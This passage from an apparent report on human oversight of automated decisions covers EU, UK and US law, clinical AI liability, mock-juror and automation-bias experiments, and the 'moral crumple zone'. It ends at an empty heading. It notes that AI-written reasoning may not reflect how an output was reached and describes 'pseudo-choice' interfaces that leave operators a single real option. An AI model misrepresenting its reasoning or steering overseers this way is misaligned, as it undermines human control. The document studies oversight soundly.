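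In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

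"Draws strongly" is a less exact test than whether a different output would have changed the decision. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score may be following the score, or its staff may have reached the same view from the applicants' payslips. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an organisation whose staff rely heavily on its own software, as the police in Durham may have done. In the SCHUFA case, treating the score as the decision closed a gap between the company that produced the score and the company that used it. An organisation that does both already has the information needed for an explanation.

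### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

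The UK test depends on what the person did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the score carried. Suppose a loan officer reads every application carefully but rejects almost everyone with a poor score. Her involvement may be meaningful under the UK test, but the company that supplied the score might still have made an automated decision under EU law. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts.

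EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, whereas UK law now generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data. A British clinic that sent all-clear letters without a radiologist reading the scans would probably need each woman's explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. EU law sets similar conditions for such data.

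### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, whether the system advises a person or makes the final decision itself. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, predicting reoffending, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Medical software is also high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

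The company that supplies the system must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's employment offices would probably have failed this requirement because advisers had little training and managers discouraged overrides, even though the advisers formally had the power to disagree.

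Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Critics doubt that people can do what such rules expect, and the experiments on over-reliance give that doubt some support. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, for example, most participants knew that the AI made mistakes but still followed much of its wrong output. A supplier could therefore warn users about automation bias, as the Act intends, without making them much better at recognising errors.

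Whether a system only supports a decision does matter for one exception to the Act's high-risk requirements. Some uses on the high-risk list are exempt if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so software like Poland's would remain high-risk even if advisers could freely overrule it.

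The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a hospital can't rely on Article 14 to get better oversight tools from a supplier, although device and data protection laws already apply.

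### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of clinical software can depend on how a clinician is meant to use it. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
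2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device whether it marks suspicious patches or clears patients by itself. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes could meet all four criteria if it is intended for doctors, but not if it is intended for patients.

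The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. It recommends that suppliers meet the fourth by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on, how well it performed in testing and what its limits are. The FDA doesn't consider independent review realistic when a clinician has to act urgently, so software for emergencies generally counts as a medical device.

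The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list as a device, partly because of concern about automation bias. Under the revised guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The evidence for preferring lists is weak. In the experiment with US radiologists described earlier, those who saw a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion much more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

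Independent review is also harder for a language model's recommendation than for one based on a simple rule. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician divides the task into three steps: checking that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. A doctor can do the first step quickly, but the other two may take her as long as working out the answer herself. The AI also generates the account of its reasoning, so that account may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

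The fourth criterion requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so software can avoid FDA scrutiny even if clinicians rarely use this safeguard. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk. But a new framework for devices wouldn't cover software that falls outside the definition of a device.

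### California's rule for insurers

Since 1 January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

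The rule lets an insurer's software approve treatment automatically but not refuse it. Software can therefore still approve unnecessary care at the insurer's expense, but a wrongful refusal, which can harm the patient, must at least pass through a human decision. This makes sense if software is good at recognising routine requests but poor at judging unusual patients.

SB 1120 requires more than a signature because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who rejected a batch of claims without opening the files, as ProPublica alleged Cigna's reviewers did, would not satisfy the law, but one who opened each file and nearly always agreed with the software might. The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to test what reviewers would decide without the software, although regulators can inspect the tools. It also doesn't apply to many employers' self-funded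 plans, which federal law governs.

The software must base its output on the patient's own clinical information, not solely on data about groups. That would rule out refusing further nursing care simply because similar patients usually leave after 17 days. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, has since adopted a similar principle. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the AMA's policies treat AI as an assistive tool in both clinical care and insurance review.

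### A physician follows a wrong recommendation

None of these rules by itself determines who compensates an injured patient. Suppose a man comes to a US hospital with chest pain. An AI recommends sending him home because it has used an old blood test instead of today's. The physician agrees, and the man has a heart attack that night. He could sue the physician, the hospital and the developer, but he would have to prove something different against each:

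| Defendant | What the patient must show | A likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | A reasonable physician would have rejected the advice, and rejecting it would probably have prevented the harm | Other careful physicians would also have sent him home |
| Hospital | It employed the negligent physician, or was itself careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the AI | The physician was an independent contractor, and the hospital had tested the AI properly |
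| Developer | The software had a defective design or an inadequate warning, which caused the harm | The physician made the decision and could have checked the test |

The claim against the physician is the most familiar. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* quotes a commentator, DeMoss, who says courts still compare the defendant with a reasonable physician in similar circumstances, whether or not she used AI. So the wrong recommendation doesn't excuse her, but following it isn't automatically negligent. If today's test was on the same screen, she should probably have noticed it. Her case is stronger if the AI didn't show which test it had used and she had no practical way to find out.

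The standard of care may change as AI improves. Medical Economics (2025) suggests that it may come to include AI, in which case a physician who ignored a correct recommendation could also be negligent. At present, a patient injured because a physician relied too little on AI would likewise have to show that a reasonable physician would have acted differently.

Proving what the AI contributed is harder. If the physician would have sent the man home anyway, the AI's error didn't cause his heart attack, though her own error may have. The developer could also argue that a correct recommendation might not have changed her mind. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors often kept a wrong answer after seeing GPT-5's correct one. A record of the physician's opinion before she saw the output would be useful evidence, but few hospitals keep one.

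The developer has further defences in the US. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, which determines whether product liability law applies. For many medical products, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by informing the physician instead of the patient. Since the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, patients generally can't bring state-law claims that would impose different safety requirements on devices approved through the FDA's strictest process. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, so patients can usually still bring such claims.

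Contracts can also shift the cost. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026), a psychiatrist warns that vendors' agreements already specify which parts of the work are the clinician's responsibility, and that many clinicians click through them. An agreement between a hospital and a developer normally can't take away a patient's right to sue, but an indemnification clause can make one reimburse the other. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate insurance held by the developer, the information they need to monitor the tool, and exemption from disclaimers in the terms of use.

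### The HeartWise case

An Alabama case shows how much depends on what the claimant alleges. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces the state supreme court's judgment of May 2023. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software used fixed protocols to label each result normal or abnormal. The software rated his heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an irregular heartbeat caused by an inherited heart condition.

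One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. The software had compared measurements with a normal range, but his family seems to have believed that the tests would find or rule out a heart defect. The family's expert said the programme suited people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on Sampson, who was 29.

The negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, failed largely because Sampson's widow had alleged that someone misinterpreted the results, which wasn't HeartWise's job. She argued on appeal that the programme was badly designed, but she hadn't alleged this in her complaint and her experts hadn't testified to it. The court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, finding enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's descriptions of its programme. The judgment is therefore less favourable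 to developers than Bettelheim's report that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but only because the defendants had never properly asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. The judgment therefore didn't establish who was responsible for the death. It does show that a patient who describes an error as bad medical judgement directs the claim at clinicians, and that holding the developer liable may require expert evidence about the software's design.

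Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. DeMoss sees no precedent for holding a developer even partly responsible when AI recommendations affect patient care. The HeartWise judgment leaves a design claim possible for a better-prepared claimant, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between Hilbert and DeMoss.

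### New product rules in the EU

Claims against developers will become easier in the EU. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

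Under the directive, if a defect and someone else's error, such as a physician's failure to catch the mistake, both caused the harm, the developer remains fully liable to the patient. The developer may be able to recover part of the cost from the other party. The physician's liability still depends on national law.

### When no physician makes the decision

If an autonomous system wrongly clears a patient with diabetic eye disease, a court has no physician's judgement to compare with a reasonable colleague's. The patient could sue the clinic if staff took poor photographs, used the software on someone it wasn't designed for or failed to arrange the next test. Otherwise the claim would mainly be against the developer, which could no longer argue that a clinician had made the final decision.

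AMA policy has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its misdiagnoses and must accept that liability. Utah similarly barred Nolla Health from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

But a wrong result doesn't prove that the software was defective. At the sensitivity IDx-DR showed in its main trial, about one in eight people with disease would get a false all-clear even when the software worked as tested. A claimant might need to show that the software performed worse than the developer had stated, that it failed for a group the developer hadn't warned about, or that a safer design was available. Otherwise, a patient harmed by an error within the known, accepted rate could receive no compensation. This can also happen when a physician misses a disease, because a missed diagnosis isn't necessarily negligent.

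### What the professional bodies want

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the US bodies that license and discipline physicians, recommended that physicians remain "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and accountable for any harm. According to Ashoo, the FSMB recognised that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its output, but still expected them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

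There are good reasons to hold the physician responsible. Physicians already answer for decisions that rely on laboratory tests and guidelines they didn't produce. The patient also knows whom to hold accountable, whereas a hospital, a developer and a data supplier could each blame the others. And the physician is often the last person who can stop a mistake, so making her responsible gives her a reason to check.

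Holding physicians responsible can't improve checking much, however, if they can't recognise the errors. Ashoo describes a 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior physicians might have detected more.

The AMA's framework of October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Its main argument, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be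 liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the supplier to be responsible for harmful errors.

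The argument is strongest where the physician couldn't have discovered the mistake. In the AMA's example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. An AI that sorts patients by urgency could also put a seriously ill patient at the back of the queue before any physician knows about him. The developer and the hospital can test for such failures across thousands of cases, whereas a physician sees one case at a time.

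The AMA represents the physicians its proposal would protect, and a broad shield could give them less reason to check the AI's recommendations. Much would depend on how the law defines "as intended." If the instructions tell physicians to review each recommendation, a physician who approved one without reading it wouldn't be protected. But the shield could cover the over-reliance that review is supposed to prevent if following the output without reviewing it counts as intended use.

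A shield could also leave some patients without compensation. Requiring developers to carry insurance doesn't help a patient who can't prove that the product was defective, since the insurer pays only if the developer is liable. The AMA's proposal would therefore work better alongside rules like the EU's, which make a defect easier to prove.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because licensing boards discipline physicians while courts award damages. A board could sanction a physician for approving advice she hadn't read, and a court could still order the developer to pay for a fault that no careful reader would have found. The positions do conflict when a physician checks the advice carefully and the patient is harmed anyway. Under the FSMB's wording, she would still be accountable, although she generally would not be liable under ordinary malpractice law.

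## Who is blamed, and how the prospect of blame changes decisions

In a US malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether a physician acted reasonably, so the verdict can depend on what ordinary people think of a doctor who disagreed with an AI. But even if we know whom observers blame, we still don't know whom experts themselves hold responsible, or whether the prospect of blame improves their decisions. A jury might find against a radiologist who thinks the hospital was at fault. Fear of such a verdict could make her search scans more carefully, or just make her less willing to overrule the software.

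### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Few real cases of this kind exist, so researchers briefly describe an invented lawsuit to members of the public and ask how they would decide it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that used two such cases and more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

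The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. These differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain bleed, Brown University gives these results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
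| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed her much more often when the AI had been right. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

Part of the penalty is reasonable, because a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how many of the AI's warnings are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, only 9 of the software's 108 flags were correct. A radiologist who rightly dismissed all 99 false alarms but wrongly dismissed one correct flag could face a lawsuit only over that mistake, and the jury might never hear about the 99 false alarms.

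Hindsight makes it harder for a radiologist to defend missing an abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI that marks the abnormality has pointed it out in advance, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images.

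Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, they were told its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Perhaps they reasoned that if the AI rarely overlooked a bleed, this one must have been hard to see. Bernstein suggests that people tend to regard AI as perfect and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know that it isn't, but that doesn't explain this result, because here the radiologist and the AI agreed.

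In March 2026 the same team published an experiment on how a radiologist could reduce the penalty. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when she read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it twice.

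The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the extra reading may have removed most of the penalty. The experiment can't show whether participants gave her credit for reading twice or for forming her own opinion first. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

A hospital could therefore have both a legal and a scientific reason to record radiologists' first opinions. But having two readings reassured mock jurors even though it didn't change the diagnosis.

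### Mock jurors and treatment decisions

Missing a bleed is plainly an error, but it is often harder to tell whether a treatment was a mistake. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. The analysis included 1,356 of them, and most of the others were excluded because they failed comprehension checks.

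Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implied less liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the US public and extended it to Germany. The researchers included 248 German physicians as well as members of the public because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the physician gave and whether the AI had recommended it.

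| Who gave the rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the original experiment, the AI's agreement raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. The legal scholars had not expected the AI's agreement to raise the rating almost twice as much as giving the standard dose did.

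A physician can choose only whether to accept the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting is rated 5.77 and rejecting 3.87, so she has a strong legal reason to accept. If it recommends the unusual dose, she has to give up either the AI's support or the protection of standard care, and the ratings are much closer (5.09 and 4.55).

Participants were also more forgiving of a physician who followed harmful advice than of one who rejected advice and caused harm. If real jurors think the same way, malpractice law penalises physicians more for relying too little on advice than for relying on it too much.

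Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The 2023 results don't support this prediction. In the US, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71, although the later experiment used different question wording and recruitment methods. The German public gave the AI's opinion even less weight, especially when the physician chose the unusual dose.

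German physicians were the most lenient group, rating the unusual dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it. They worked at four academic hospitals, so they may not be typical of the experts courts appoint.

### The gap between mock verdicts and real cases

Mock jurors usually read about a page and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and then deliberate. Real jurors may also have to decide whether the physician's mistake caused the injury, which the treatment experiments took as given.

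In Bernstein's experiment, 56% of participants sided with the patient even with no AI involved, whereas doctors usually win real US malpractice trials. A 2009 review by the legal scholar Philip Peters found that doctors won about half of jury trials even when the evidence of negligence was strong. The experiments are therefore more reliable for showing that disagreeing with a correct AI increases blame than for estimating how often a radiologist would lose at trial.

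It will take time to check the experiments against real verdicts. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, according to Penn State, and Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Jurors' attitudes can affect settlements too, because each side negotiates with a likely verdict in mind.

All these experiments also use cases in which someone has already been harmed. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a physician's risk of liability depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of losing a case if harm occurs. If following the AI would harm the patient 20% of the time, and the physician would be liable in 30% of those cases, her overall risk would be 6%. If rejecting the advice would cause harm only 5% of the time but make her liable in 60% of those cases, her risk would be 3%. She would be safer rejecting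 the advice, even though jurors would judge her more harshly if the patient were harmed.

### How responsible experts and operators feel

Radiologists expect to carry much of the blame for an AI's errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a harmful outcome involving AI. Another 41% favoured sharing responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

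How responsible people feel may depend on how much choice the system leaves them. Faas, Uth and colleagues tested this in *Don't blame me* (2026) with 274 members of the public who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

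A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The correct action was always available during the first nine flights. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant did, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they understood less and had done less to cause it. The developer's rated responsibility didn't differ between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's rated responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

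Participants with one action also made the best decisions and made them fastest, but their own judgement added nothing. During the first nine flights the one available action was always correct, so they could only change the outcome for the worse, by rejecting it.

People choosing between two actions felt about as responsible as people choosing among six, although the AI had ruled out most of the alternatives. A designer could exploit this by leaving the operator one sensible action and one obviously bad one. The operator would still feel responsible, but the AI would in effect have made the decision. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and consider it unreasonable to hold someone responsible for them.

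The participants were not experts and knew that no real drone would crash. Professionals who have trained for the job and expect an investigation after an accident might feel responsible even when they have only one action available.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She is particularly concerned about weapons that people fire remotely using screens. One of her examples is the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, little training, and displays that were often wrong. The case shows how little control such operators can have, but Cummings relies on other research to infer that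 they felt less responsible.

### Whether accountability reduces automation errors

If people check an AI less because they feel less responsible, making them answer for the result might make them check more. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a flight simulator, varying which part of their performance the students would have to justify.

Skitka's *Automation* describes a related experiment from the same research programme, which shows the difficulty the students faced. Participants used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

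| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but it also caused errors that students could have avoided by looking at a gauge.

In the 2000 experiment, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission, but those who had to answer for their speed or how well they tracked the target did not. An organisation can therefore hold people strictly accountable and still not get better checking, as happened with Robodebt's targets for issuing debt notices.

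A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they had been told they would be accountable.

By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a simulator, the change had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. This doesn't establish that the feeling caused the checking, because a conscientious pilot may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

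Students normally have nothing at stake in an experiment, whereas pilots already answer to their airline, regulator and passengers. Having to answer to a researcher as well may make little difference to them. Doctors are more like pilots in this respect, so the student experiments probably overstate what a new accountability rule would achieve in a hospital.

Accountability also doesn't help people who can't recognise the errors, like the junior clinicians in the study Ashoo describes. And responsibility may weaken when several people share it. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", in which people make less effort in a group, and suggests that users may come to treat the computer as another member of the group. If so, a radiologist might read a scan less carefully when she knows an AI will also read it.

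### Recommendations that make a decision easier to defend

A person who expects blame can protect herself by making a better decision or one that is easier to defend. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky's bail system that gave judges little new information but affected how easily they could defend their decisions.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court official phones a judge to describe the case, and the judge sets bail within minutes. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high, and the official could tell the judge the rating. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating the risk stayed the same.

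If judges used the algorithm only to predict what defendants would do, the recommendation should have made no difference to those who already knew the ratings. Albright compares this theory with one in which judges also care about blame. Since only mistaken releases come to light, a judge in Albright's model releases a defendant without money bail if:

*chance of misconduct × blame for a release that goes wrong < chance that money bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone*

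Suppose that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that a judge weighs the blame for a bad release five times as heavily as detaining someone. She will release defendants whose risk of misconduct is below 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her limit rises to 20%. She would now release a defendant with a 15% risk, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. After the law changed, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Some of the rise may have come from the ratings, because the law also required officials to tell judges about them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, the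 recommendation itself raised decisions not to require money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even among defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges hardly needed an algorithm to recognise that these people were low-risk.

These results show that recommendations can change decisions without changing predictions, but they don't show that blame was the reason. Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges might instead have deferred to the legislature's view of how strict bail should be, or wanted to avoid giving a reason for an override, although saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough of a reason. Albright also cites anecdotes that support the blame theory. Judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only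 because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal after a defendant who had been given low bail, against the risk assessment, committed a lethal crime.

Reducing blame in this way could improve some decisions. If judges are criticized only for releasing people, they may detain too many, and a recommendation to release could offset that. More scrutiny doesn't necessarily make decisions better. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have become more cautious before elections but no more accurate, and their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

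Radiologists may face a similar incentive. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that disagreeing with an AI has become too risky, because a radiologist who turns out to be wrong will have the AI's finding used against her. If she orders a follow-up test to be safe, the patient has the worry and discomfort, and others share the expense. Fear of blame would then reduce misses but increase false alarms. The mock-juror experiments didn't test whether radiologists behave this way.

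### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it at the person's expense.

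In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was in control, and had cut the number of people monitoring each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

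Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a system that usually worked, a task people are known to do badly. Blaming only her ignored the decisions that had made her the last safeguard.

Someone blamed for an error involving an AI is a moral crumple zone only if they had little control over the outcome. A radiologist who has time to study a correct flag and dismisses it has real control, much more than a Patriot operator with ten seconds and a faulty display.

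### Does requiring oversight protect people?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. And by making algorithms look safe, they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

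If this argument and Elish's idea are both right, an agency can avoid responsibility twice. Before adopting a system, it can answer doubts about accuracy by promising that an official will check each decision. If the system then fails, the agency can say that the official should have caught the mistake.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public should then be able to review the justification. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* likewise argues that a reviewer may be technically able to intervene without being in a position to scrutinise the output.

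Human oversight sometimes works, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that oversight never does. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County and the arbitrators in the London screening study caught many of the errors they were given. But researchers know this only because they measured it. Most of the rules discussed so far require oversight without requiring anyone to measure whether it works, and Green's proposal would add that requirement.

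In a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) explains their reasoning. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, but choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines often don't fit patients who have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or unusual goals. A good doctor will therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

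Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". The experiments with students give this some support, since students checked more when they had to justify their accuracy. But the evidence from bail judges suggests people who expect blame may also choose the option that is easiest to defend. A doctor worried about a lawsuit could follow the AI's standard recommendation even when departing from it would be better for her patient, which is the opposite of what Parsons and Rodman want.

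Their view is more compatible with Green's and Elish's than it first appears, because they accept that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves hundreds of recommendations without time to read them would not meet that condition. The two sides disagree mainly about whether hospitals will preserve the conditions for such reasoning. If hospitals don't, holding clinicians responsible would make them moral crumple zones.

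### The strike on a school in Minab

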